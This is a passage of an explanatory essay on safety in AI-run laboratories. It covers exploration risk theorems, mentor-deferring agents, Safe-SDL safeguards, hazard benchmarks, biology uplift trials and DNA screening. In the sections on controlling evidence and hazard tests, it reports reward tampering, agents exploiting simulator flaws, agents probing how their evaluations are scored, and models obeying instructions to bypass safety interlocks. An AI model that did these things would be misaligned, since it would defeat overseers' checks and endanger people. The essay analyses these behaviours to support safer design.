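Independent replication is the usual remedy, and Asharq Al-Awsat raises the question of whether another team could get the same result as a self-driving laboratory. Machine-readable protocols should make this easier, since a second laboratory can run exactly the same steps. But a second laboratory with the same robot, trough and protocol as Google's would have reproduced the fault on channel 8. A more demanding test uses different equipment or measures the outcome differently. Even the scrutiny of A-Lab did not include such a test, because Leeman and colleagues reinterpreted its data without making the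 materials again.

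## Why exploration can cause harm

A-Lab could heat another batch of powder when a synthesis failed, and VERID's agents could draw more dye. But some experiments allow no second attempt because they cause a loss that no later action can reverse. An agent that keeps exploring, by trying things to find out what they do, may face that danger many times.

### How small risks add up

Suppose an agent explores at step t with probability 1/t and otherwise repeats whatever has worked best so far. Each exploration carries a 1% chance of ruin, which ends the agent's activity for good. Its chance of surviving T steps is

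(1 − 0.01/1) × (1 − 0.01/2) × (1 − 0.01/3) × … × (1 − 0.01/T)

The agent's chance of surviving a million steps is about 87%, although a surviving agent explores only about 14 times in that period. The chance falls to one half after roughly 10³⁰ steps and eventually tends to zero, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

An agent that explores with probability 1/t² is much safer. Its chance of survival stays near 98% even if it runs forever, because it explores only 1.64 times on average (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …). But it eventually stops exploring. After step 1,000, it has a 99.9% chance of never trying anything new again, so it would almost certainly miss a better option that appeared at step 2,000.

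If every exploration carries the same independent risk, any other schedule also leads to one of these outcomes. Ruin is eventually certain if the exploration probabilities have an infinite sum, and exploration eventually stops if the sum is finite. Avoiding both requires making explorations safer over time. If the risk of each one fell as 1%/t, an agent could explore forever with probability 1/t and still have a 98% chance of never coming to ruin.

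### An agent that has to try everything

One standard of success for learning agents, asymptotic optimality, requires them to explore forever. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, under one assumption about its environment, an agent that meets this standard will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

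At each step, the agent picks an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The environment never resets. The *value* of a policy is a weighted average of its expected future rewards, with less weight on distant rewards. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, the gap between its value and the best possible value shrinks to zero with probability 1. It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average gap over all steps so far shrinks to zero, which allows occasional lapses.

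The standard compares the agent with the best policy from its current position. An agent that has driven off a cliff still meets the standard, because no policy would do better from the bottom.

Cohen and colleagues assume that in the true environment, no course of action leads to near-perfect rewards for the rest of time. They call this the No Heaven Assumption. It still allows a perfect reward on any number of separate occasions.

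Under the theorem, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable situation in which a fixed plan would cause the event with at least some minimum probability, such as 1%. The agent is therefore either destroyed or eventually stops getting such opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second case incapacitation. For example, an autopilot that can no longer crash the plane probably has too little control to fly it. They prove a slightly weaker result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents.

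The proof also applies to events other than the agent's own destruction, such as the death of every fish in a neighbour's pond, provided that the agent's observations would reveal them.

An example shows how the proof works. An agent has pressed a red button n times and will never press it again. A second possible environment is identical until someone presses the button once more, after which every reward is 1. A program could simulate this second environment, so the guarantee covers it. The agent has seen the same history in both environments, so it leaves the button alone in both. In the second, it therefore misses perfect rewards forever, and the gap between its value and the best possible value never shrinks to zero.

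An agent with the guarantee must therefore press the button infinitely often. The same argument applies to any plan a program could carry out from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% for 100 attempts and 0.004% for 1,000.

The argument depends on this assumption because an agent that already received near-perfect rewards would lose almost nothing by ignoring the button. But according to Cohen and colleagues, all the asymptotically optimal agents designed so far try everything even in such an environment.

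The agent has to test the button even if it thinks the button is very unlikely to lead to perfect rewards, because a guarantee that holds in every environment requires testing even absurd possibilities. One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never safely find out.

### Agents with weaker guarantees

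The theorem does not apply to agents that can dismiss a possibility as too unlikely or too dangerous to test. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives a reward of 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. There is a 50% chance that the date never comes and a 25% chance that it has already arrived. Each reward counts for 10% less than the one before.

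An agent that tries the second action once at the start, and continues with it only if it gives a reward, can expect a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent instead tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will ever give a reward is now 1 in 103, and another attempt is worth at most 0.455. An agent that maximises expected reward then never explores again. It accepts a chance of about 1% that the second action would give twice its present reward, so it is not asymptotically optimal.

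The theorem does not apply to some guarantees because they cover fewer environments. Many results in reinforcement learning assume that an agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. That may be reasonable for a greenhouse controller with safe limits on every setting, but it is a poor assumption for a surgical robot. Cohen and colleagues argue that methods built on this assumption may fail catastrophically where it is false.

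Even the agent that explores with probability 1/t explores less thoroughly than the theorem requires. If a door opens only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, there is a 29% chance that this agent never explores while the door is open. The calculation with 1/t therefore shows how risk accumulates, but not for an agent that meets the theorem's standard.

The theorem rules out the goal of designing an agent that eventually masters whatever world it is in and can be trusted to survive the process. It does not predict what will happen to any particular system, or when an agent will be destroyed. An agent that would survive for 10³⁰ steps may be safe enough for any practical purpose.

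Even with weaker guarantees, an agent's first attempt at an action can do lasting harm. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with two untried actions, where one leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. If the agent can't tell in advance which is which, no method can guarantee a good result. Someone has to give the agent prior knowledge, make its mistakes reversible, or help it when it asks.

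### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose an idealised agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. When it would otherwise explore, it hands control to a mentor, either a person or a trusted existing system, and learns from what happens. The rest of the time, it takes the action that looks best given its current beliefs.

Mentee decides when to hand over by calculating information gain. It assigns probabilities to possible environments and to possible policies of the mentor, then works out how much it expects to learn about both if the mentor acts for the next m steps. If that expected gain is Vₘ, sessions of length m add to the probability of deferring in proportion to

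min(1, ηVₘ/m)

where η is a constant that the designer picks. Longer sessions get less weight, and the full formula also uses recent values of Vₘ so that Mentee does not abandon a session too early.

Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty. If it starts with 20 bits, it can expect at most 20 separate sessions that each provide one bit of information. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability that Mentee defers to its mentor tends to zero, and that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position.

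Mentee, an agent that can defer to a mentor, was tested on a 10 × 10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps that, once entered, gave a reward of −30 at every step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to it on about 7% of steps. Averaged over 20 simulations, Mentee collected more reward than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. The mentor's knowledge of the traps gave Mentee a large advantage, so the results are better evidence for the value of a safe mentor than for the quality of Mentee's rule for deciding when to defer.

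Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and Mentee has no protection when it acts on its own beliefs. It may generalise badly and enter a trap that it wrongly predicts is safe. Its guarantee would not account for the accident, because it compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over in the same trap. Plaut and colleagues object to such comparisons because a vehicle cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

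Alternatively, the agent can act while the mentor vetoes dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues prefer this if the mentor can recognise danger reliably, because it interferes less with the agent. They doubt that mentors can do so in many complex environments. For example, a pilot might never make a certain strange sequence of control movements, yet fail to see why it is dangerous when a machine proposes it.

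### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Later researchers have tried to prevent the accidents that Mentee's guarantee doesn't account for. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) give each decision a payoff equal to the probability that it avoids catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these payoffs. Learning theory ordinarily requires only that the average error per decision become small, but 1,000 decisions that are each 99.9% safe leave only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout.

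The agent may ask a mentor what to do, and it assumes that advice about one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, without further assumptions, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case if the share of situations it asks about shrinks toward zero, even if the mentor never would.

Suppose each case is a number between 0 and 1, in a range split into 10,000 equal sections. A coin toss decides which of two actions is right in each section. The wrong action carries a 0.005% chance of catastrophe in the middle of a section and none at the edges. An agent that faces a million cases and asks which action is right in 1,000 of them has to guess in at least nine sections out of ten. If half its guesses are wrong, its chance of getting through all million cases without a catastrophe is about 0.001%.

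That problem is hopeless because the right actions follow no pattern. The paper gives an algorithm for settings where the mentor's policy belongs to a family that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn, such as "operate if the spot is larger than a certain size". A standard learning method suggests an action, and the agent looks for the most similar earlier case in which the mentor took that action. If that case is similar enough to the current one, the agent takes the suggested action. Otherwise it asks for and follows the mentor's advice. It also asks at random times to keep improving its suggestions.

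As the number of decisions grows, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor tends to zero, and so does the share of cases in which it asks the mentor. The total extra risk can be lower over a longer period, even though risk only accumulates, because the agent sets its threshold for "close enough" according to how many decisions lie ahead. An agent with more decisions to make is therefore more cautious from the start.

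The 2025 paper extends the result to environments in which actions have lasting effects and the agent also has to earn rewards. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state, so the comparison includes all the reward the agent loses by falling into a trap.

The price is a large number of questions. If n numbers describe each situation and the agent makes T decisions, the bound on the number of questions grows as

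T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

Ignoring constants, the bound on questions is about 3% of a million decisions when n is 1, 18% when n is 3 and 53% when n is 10. An agent may need fewer questions than that, but real situations usually take far more than ten numbers to describe.

The agent must also be able to tell which situations are alike. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3-millimetre spot and a 3.1-millimetre spot usually carry similar risks of cancer, but if the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimetres, a measure of similarity based on size would mislead the agent. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better measure would treat the two spots as different, but the agent would need that measure before it encountered the dangerous case.

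Asking a mentor for help is least useful when an AI system most needs to run its own experiments. If nobody has made a compound before, the mentor may know no more about its dangers than the system does. A guarantee that the system will do almost as well as the mentor then offers little protection, although the mentor can still decide not to make the compound. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

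### Agents that seek information

The agents discussed so far explore to earn rewards later. A *knowledge-seeking agent* seeks information for its own sake, as do many algorithms for choosing causal interventions. Its behavior depends on how it measures information.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes two kinds of knowledge-seeking agent. An entropy-seeking agent looks for results that it cannot predict, while an information-seeking agent looks for results that should change its beliefs. Suppose an agent can toss a coin that it knows to be fair, or a second coin that is equally likely to be fair or double-headed. The fair coin's result has an entropy of 1 bit but gives no information. The second coin's result gives 0.31 bits of information about the coin, but its entropy is only 0.81 bits, so the entropy-seeking agent would toss the fair coin forever.

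Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, define an information-seeking agent that does not mistake noise for information. They show that it learns to predict the consequences of actions, even those it does not take, and that it avoids actions leading to inescapable traps. Seeking information gives the agent some reason for caution, since it would have little left to learn if it were stuck in a trap.

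The agent is probably protected only from traps it has reason to expect. Two of the agents that fell into traps in Cohen and colleagues' grid chose what to explore by information gain in much the same way. The goal of gaining information also doesn't protect anyone else. If a harmless trial of an additive would yield 0.39 bits and a trial that ruins the neighbour's pond would yield 0.40, an agent that maximises bits runs the second one. Its owner would have to count the damage in its payoff, as in the calculation of an experiment's net value.

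A knowledge-seeking agent does have one advantage over other agents. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau consider what four idealised agents would do with a "delusion box", which sits between an agent and the world and which the agent can program to replace its observations with anything it likes.

An agent that maximises reward would program the box to show the maximum reward of 1. Suppose the agent believes with probability P that the box works, and expects an average reward of r if the box works but the agent doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P, and leaving it alone is worth at most Pr + (1 − P). The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds if r is 0.5. An agent that seeks a goal defined by its observations would also fake those observations. An agent that tries to predict its observations would replace them with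 something easy to predict.

The knowledge-seeking agent eventually has no reason to use the box, because the box shows only what the agent has programmed it to show. The agent can learn more from the outside world.

Ring and Orseau present most of this as informal argument, and *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that their arguments are not complete proofs. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds conditions under which the knowledge-seeking agent would prefer real observations. One is that the delusion box cannot generate random observations, because an entropy-seeking agent supplied with random noise might never observe its real environment again. Another is that the agent cannot already predict its environment.

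The reward maximiser becomes more dangerous if it can also lose its own code. Once the box supplies perfect rewards, the agent only needs to keep running to maximise them. Ring and Orseau argue that, under certain conditions, its best policy is identical to that of an agent whose only goal is survival.

### When it pays to control the evidence

A *causal influence diagram* is a causal graph that also marks an agent's decisions and payoffs. Researchers including Tom Everitt, a co-author of the theorem on robust agents, use these diagrams to find out what an agent has an incentive to control. The agent can gain by controlling a variable only if a path of arrows leads from its decision through that variable to its payoff.

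Suppose an agent runs a greenhouse where a camera estimates the yield. The agent is meant to affect its payoff by changing the yield, which the camera then measures (action → yield → camera → payoff). If the agent can also move the camera, it can affect the payoff without changing the yield (action → camera → payoff). Whether it gains by doing so depends on the payoff.

| What the payoff depends on | When controlling the camera helps the agent |
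|---|---|
| The yield that the camera reports | When the camera reports more than the real yield |
| How well the agent predicts the camera's reports | When the camera shows the same picture every day |
| The real yield | When better pictures lead to better decisions |
| Information about what makes the plants grow | When the pictures become more informative |

In the last two rows, the agent still has an incentive to control the camera, but only to make it a better instrument. Scientists do the same when they calibrate their equipment. Stopping tampering by preventing an agent from touching its instruments would also prevent useful work. For example, VERID's agent had to change how the robot mixed dye to get reliable readings.

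Rewarding an agent for information can still give it a bad incentive, because it can create uncertainty in order to resolve it. Suppose a laboratory rewards its agent for every bit it learns about the contents of eight bottles. The agent could have a robot shuffle the labels without keeping a record, which creates log₂(8!) = 15.3 bits of uncertainty, and then be rewarded for 15.3 bits by testing the bottles. The laboratory would know no more than before and would have used up some of each sample. Rewarding only information about a question fixed in advance, such as which causal graph describes the plants, would remove this incentive.

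An agent may also gain by learning how its evaluators will judge it, just as ARIA's agents could gain by reading the logs of earlier runs. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that the agents that had attacked the AI company Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their test was scored, though the investigators inferred this motive.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, warn about *reward tampering*, in which an AI system gains control of the mechanism that rewards it. They report that a leading developer had already observed one model's unsuccessful attempts to do this. If tampering is feasible, they argue, the best way to maximise reward is to tamper and then prevent anyone from interfering, which gives the system a reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. The same reasoning applies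 to a system rewarded for gaining information, if it can control the source of that information or the program that measures it.

Bengio and colleagues propose a non-agentic "Scientist AI", designed so that its outputs do not affect its payoff. Its training objective does not depend on interactions with the real world, so the system cannot improve its score by changing what it will later observe. It can also answer questions about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence, which prevents it from making a forecast come true by announcing it. They argue that people could use its predictions to design experiments without training an agent to seek rewards.

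This would reduce the incentive to tamper, but an experiment that people ran on the system's advice could still do harm.

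## Accidents, misuse and human subjects

A laboratory run by software can do harm even if its agent never tampers with an instrument or explores for its own sake. Carrying out an ordinary instruction can start a fire, a customer can order work that nobody should do, and an experiment can include people who never agreed to take part.

### When a valid command is unsafe

Control software usually checks whether a machine can carry out a command. "Heat vessel 3 to 90 degrees" passes if vessel 3 has a heater that reaches 90 degrees, but whether the heating is safe depends on what the vessel contains. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposal for safeguards in self-driving laboratories, calls this difference the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap". A language model can write a correctly formatted protocol that uses the wrong reaction conditions, puts steps in the wrong order or follows outdated safety advice.

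A sequence of commands can be dangerous even when each command is allowed. Suppose an empty waste tank holds 10 litres and the software permits any transfer of up to 2 litres. Five full transfers fill the tank and the sixth floods the floor, though the software permits all six. Order matters too. Closing a valve and starting a pump are each harmless alone, but starting the pump after closing the valve builds up pressure. A program that checks each command separately will miss both problems. To catch them, it has to track the state that earlier commands left behind.

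In an ordinary laboratory, people catch many of these mistakes. For example, a chemist who sees a liquid start to boil can turn down the heat. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rise of the Robochemist* that robots find it hard to detect boiling, condensing gas or crystals forming in a solution, and that a spill or a misplaced vial can make a whole workflow fail. But automation also keeps staff away from hazardous substances, so the same accident may injure fewer people. This protection is incomplete because people still set up the machines and step in when they stop.

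*Safe-SDL* lists several kinds of incident from automated laboratories, including reactions that overheated under conditions an AI system had recommended, robots that collided, and materials that the system mixed up. It gives no counts, so the list doesn't show how often such incidents happen.

One of its cases resembles the A-Lab dispute. An AI-directed synthesis made the intended product along with an unwanted one of the same mass, and the mass spectrometer could not distinguish them. The system continued to the next steps and produced a complex mixture. Nobody was hurt, but software that misidentifies a vessel's contents cannot assess whether the next step is safe.

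### Operating limits

The first safeguard in *Safe-SDL* is an *operational design domain*, a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system is supposed to work safely. The designers write these conditions as a list of constraints on the state x of the laboratory, which includes temperatures, pressures, positions and the contents of each container:

cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every constraint i

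For the waste tank, the constraint is "volume − 10 ≤ 0". A program that checks this constraint against the predicted result of each transfer will block the sixth.

A fixed limit may come too late if the danger has momentum, as when a vessel keeps heating after someone turns the heater off. *Safe-SDL* therefore adds a *control barrier function*, h(x), which measures how much safety margin remains. A controller lets the margin shrink only slowly, and more slowly as it runs out. In the simplest version, the rule is

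rate of change of h ≥ −γh

where γ is a constant that the designers choose. Suppose the limit is 80 °C and γ is 0.1 per minute. The margin is 80 − T, so the temperature T may rise by at most 0.1 × (80 − T) degrees per minute. That is 2 degrees per minute at 60 °C and 0.2 at 78 °C. If the AI system asks for 5 degrees per minute at 60 °C, the controller substitutes 2, the nearest permitted value. If it asks for 1, the controller leaves the command alone.

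The mathematics guarantees that the vessel stays below 80 °C only if the model of the vessel is accurate and the equipment can always do what the rule requires. If a reaction gives off heat faster than the cooling system can remove it, no command from the controller will keep the temperature down.

### Simulation before execution

The controller deals with a process that is already running. To stop a bad plan earlier, *Safe-SDL* requires each operation to go through a fixed sequence:

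1. The AI system submits the change it wants to make.
2. The software locks the equipment involved, so that no other process can use it, and records the current state.
3. A simulation predicts the whole course of the operation.
4. A separate check compares the prediction with the operating limits.
5. The robots carry out the operation, and stop if the measurements depart too far from the prediction.
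6. The sensors confirm the final state before the software releases the equipment.

Simulating the whole reaction matters because it may end at a safe temperature after passing through a dangerous one. In the paper's main example, an AI system plans to add all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts a spike to 300 °C, more than the reactor can handle, so the software rejects the plan. The AI system then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which the software accepts.

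*Safe-SDL* borrows the idea from databases, where a transaction either completes or leaves no trace. The comparison fails at step 5, because a robot cannot unmix two liquids the way a database can reverse a half-finished change. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the earlier steps.

It also depends on what the simulation includes. VERID's digital twin, for example, approved a faulty dilution because it did not model how dye settles. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) recommends using simulations to filter out bad ideas, but warns against treating them as equal to physical tests. It adds that agents are good at finding simulator flaws that let them earn a reward without achieving the real aim. An agent rewarded for getting its plans approved might therefore learn to write plans that are safe only in the simulator.

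New reactions are the hardest case, because nobody has measured how much heat they release. *Safe-SDL* suggests assuming the worst about them and restricting the conditions until experiments provide better data. This is sensible, but it puts the tightest limits on the experiments that would be most informative.

### Barriers that software cannot override

An *interlock* is a device that prevents a dangerous combination of conditions, for example by cutting the power to a robot arm when someone opens its enclosure. If the interlock is a switch in the power line, no command from the AI system can bypass it. A relief valve on a pressure vessel opens at a set pressure even if every computer has failed.

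Some processes happen too fast for any protection other than limits built into the equipment. *Safe-SDL* gives the example of a heating technique that passes 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds, much faster than a person could react. Designers can make such equipment safer by limiting the energy available, so that the materials can withstand even a complete failure.

Several barriers together can be far safer than one if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a simulation and a controller each miss 10% of dangerous commands. If their failures are independent, only 1% of dangerous commands get past both. But if both use the same model of the reactor, and errors in that model make them miss the same 5% of dangerous commands, at least 5% get through. A relief valve doesn't use the model, so it may still prevent the accidents those commands would cause.

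The evidence for the whole framework is thin so far. *Safe-SDL* analyses existing systems that contain some of its safeguards, cites others' tests of language models, and describes the catalyst example as a documented intervention. It does not count how many dangerous commands the safeguards stopped or missed, or how many harmless ones they blocked, and it leaves deployment results to a future version.

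It also suggests that a system could earn more freedom after completing, typically, hundreds of operations without an incident. Such a record is weak evidence about rare accidents. After 300 operations without an incident, the true incident rate could still be almost 1%, or about ten incidents a day in a laboratory that runs 1,000 operations a day.

### How well models recognise laboratory hazards

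Safeguards outside the model matter more when the model can't reliably recognise danger. In *LabSafety Bench*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested 19 models with 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios. GPT-4o scored highest on the text questions, at 86.55%, but no model scored above 70% at identifying the hazards in a scenario. *Safe-SDL* cites these results, among others, to show that laboratories need other safeguards. But the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the systems that laboratories can use in late 2026.

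Newer tests have found a similar gap between answering questions and noticing hazards. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) used a robot with cameras on its head, torso and wrists to record 164 tasks at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. Some tasks were harmless, while others required the model to stop and alert a person, or to refuse. The models had to answer multiple-choice questions about the scenes, and to describe the hazards and plan a safe response in their own words.

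| | Multiple choice | Open-ended safety score | Plans that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 92.0% | 87.3% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.6% | 42.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.2% | 51.2% | 41.5% |

Multiple-choice questions are easier partly because the options list the possible hazards. In a real laboratory, a robot has to spot the open bottle or the clear glass beaker without such a list. Sun and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to write many of the candidate tasks, which may have made the final set easier or harder for that model than for the others.

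*LabOPBench* (2026) includes somewhat newer models and reports two scores for each on 21 questions about experiment safety. GPT-5.5 scored 42.9% and 50.8%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33.3% and 40.5%. Each answer is worth almost 5 points, so the test is too small to rank the models, but neither scored nearly high enough to make other safeguards unnecessary. Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

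Recognising a hazard is also different from refusing to create one. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave 22 models dangerous instructions for robots in 3,403 scenarios, most of them outside laboratories. GPT-5.2 carried out 9.02% of the instructions and Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out 69.41%. Yet Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most resistant of the models to tricks meant to get harmful answers to scientific questions, giving way only 1.64% of the time. A model that reliably refuses to write dangerous text may therefore still carry out dangerous instructions for a robot.

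Even GPT-5.2 followed 32% of the instructions to disable or bypass a safety system. That figure probably comes from only about 25 scenarios, but a laboratory should put its interlocks out of the model's reach without waiting for a better estimate. Tong and colleagues also recommend fixed limits and monitors outside the model.

None of these tests measures an accident rate. A laboratory with good barriers may run more safely with a model that scores 50% than a laboratory with poor barriers does with a model that scores 95%.

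### Misuse and practical skill

Someone who intends harm, such as by making a biological weapon, needs knowledge, materials and practical skill. AI systems may supply some of the knowledge. A *remote laboratory*, also called a cloud laboratory, runs experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet, so it could supply much of the skill.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much language models help beginners with hands-on laboratory work. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading language models of the time, with the developers' safety filters for such requests switched off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks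 that resemble the stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a virus not known to cause disease.

On the study's main measure, four of the 77 people with language models completed the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from language models cutting a beginner's chance of success by about three quarters to more than doubling it.

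The separate tasks gave some signs of a benefit. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. But the second comparison leaves out 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. If access to the models affected who stayed, the groups were no longer comparable despite randomisation, and the difference may not be due to the models.

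After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that language models make a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes no effect and a modest reduction in success. People with the models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 separate steps that the researchers tracked.

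The trial was too small for its main question. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of people without models and 40% of people with them to finish the central tasks. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would be a rise from 6.6% to about 12%.

### Why the trial does not settle the question

The participants had to do the laboratory work themselves. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold a pipette or what healthy cells look like. A customer of a remote laboratory would need much less of that knowledge, because the laboratory's robots and staff can already do the work.

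Other problems would remain. In one task, the models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and a robot would carry out a wrong design without correcting it. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes. Participants in the trial also had an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which someone acting alone would have to obtain.

Better models and robots might have a large effect together even if each has a small effect alone, like the seeds that grow only with both water and fertiliser. A trial of language models without robots cannot detect such an effect. Detecting it would take four groups of people, like the four sets of cultures in the Chalmers yeast experiments. The trial could use harmless materials throughout, as Hong and colleagues did.

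*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study of beginners who did written and programming tasks. Such a study can show how much knowledge the models add, but again it cannot show what happens when someone else does the physical work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case or as an estimate for models connected to automated laboratories.

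### Screening customers and requests

A remote laboratory can also refuse a request after checking who the customer is, what materials the work needs and what the whole procedure would produce. *Safe-SDL* mentions Emerald Cloud Lab, a commercial service that authenticates its users, encrypts their messages and compares their commands with the experiments they are authorised to run. These checks stop an intruder from sending commands in a customer's name, but they do not reveal a real customer's purpose. The laboratory therefore also needs to check whether the customer belongs to a genuine institution and has a plausible reason for the work.

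*Safe-SDL* also recommends that the laboratory keep its own list of permitted materials and check every request against it. The list does not depend on the language model's judgement, so it still applies if someone tricks the model into planning something harmful.

Companies that make DNA to order face a similar task. Many of them compare each order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, and ask further questions when they find a match. They have to investigate many innocent customers to find a guilty one. Suppose that one order in 100,000 is malicious, and that the software flags 99% of malicious orders and 1% of the rest. Of 10 million orders, it would flag 99 malicious ones and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one flagged order in 1,000 would be malicious. A match is therefore a reason to check the customer, and companies have to rely mainly on that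 check to tell malicious orders from harmless ones.

In the United States, a framework issued by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2024 required recipients of federal research funds to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. Privately funded buyers could still use suppliers that don't. The minimum length of sequence to be screened was due to fall from 200 DNA letters to 50 in October 2026. But an executive order of May 2025 gave the office 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and the deadline passed without a new version, so whether the 50-letter minimum takes effect depends on the new version.

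Britain published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would place binding duties on sellers of some biotechnology products, including synthetic DNA. The proposal has no legal force until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

Screening also has technical gaps. Each supplier sees only its own orders, so it cannot recognise a worrying pattern across several companies unless they share information. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software often failed to recognise their sequences. The team worked with the software's makers before publishing, and the updated programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to still work. Because the programs still missed a few per cent, a laboratory should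 not rely on sequence matching alone.

DNA rules also cover only one of the things a customer might buy. A customer may send a remote laboratory material obtained elsewhere, and the supplier's check on a DNA order does not cover the experiment that follows. To address this, the laboratory would have to screen the experiments it is asked to run, ideally by a standard its competitors also follow, so that a customer it refuses cannot go to one of them instead.

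### Experiments on people

Some experiments can harm the people they study. *Informed consent* means that people learn what a study involves, including its risks, then agree freely to take part and can leave if they change their minds. An ethics board reviews the plan beforehand, because participants may not be able to judge the risks and researchers have an interest in going ahead.

In the novice trial, a review board approved the protocol and every later amendment. Participants gave written consent after researchers told them they could withdraw without penalty, and all had safety training before entering the laboratory.

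AI systems have begun to run studies on people too. *Virtuous Machines* (2025) describes a system that designed three psychology studies, on visual working memory, mental rotation and the vividness of mental images. The system collected data online from 288 participants, wrote the analysis code and drafted the papers. Psychologists have used tasks like these for decades, and the risk to participants was small.

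Small risks add up if an AI system runs many studies. Suppose one participant in 1,000 finds a task seriously distressing. A study with 288 people has a 25% chance of including at least one such person, so a review board looking only at that study would probably see no problem. A hundred similar studies would distress about 29 people. A board reviewing the system's work would therefore need to look at the whole series, with reports of harm from all the studies in one place.

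The supply of volunteers is a further constraint. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI systems to make hypotheses very easy to produce, while clinical trials will still need people, who are already hard to recruit. If many AI-designed trials compete for the same patients, more of them may end up too small to answer their questions. Participants would have taken risks in trials that produced little or no knowledge. Hong and colleagues' trial was too small to answer its main question despite careful planning.

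### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Human researchers designed the best-known AI experiment on people who had not consented. Change My View is a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In April 2025 its moderators disclosed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there over about four months. Some comments were written as invented characters, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For others, a language model had first guessed a user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, so that the argument could be tailored to them.

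The researchers measured how often users said that a comment had changed their view. A draft of their results put the rate for AI comments at three to six times the rate for human ones. They had randomized the kind of AI comment, but not whether a comment came from an AI or a person. The comparison with people was therefore observational and could be confounded, for instance if people wrote many of their comments too late for anyone to read them.

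The researchers defended the experiment by saying that they had read every comment before posting it, that the topic was important, and that telling users would have made the test unrealistic. Each point has some merit. For example, people may respond differently if they know they are arguing with a machine.

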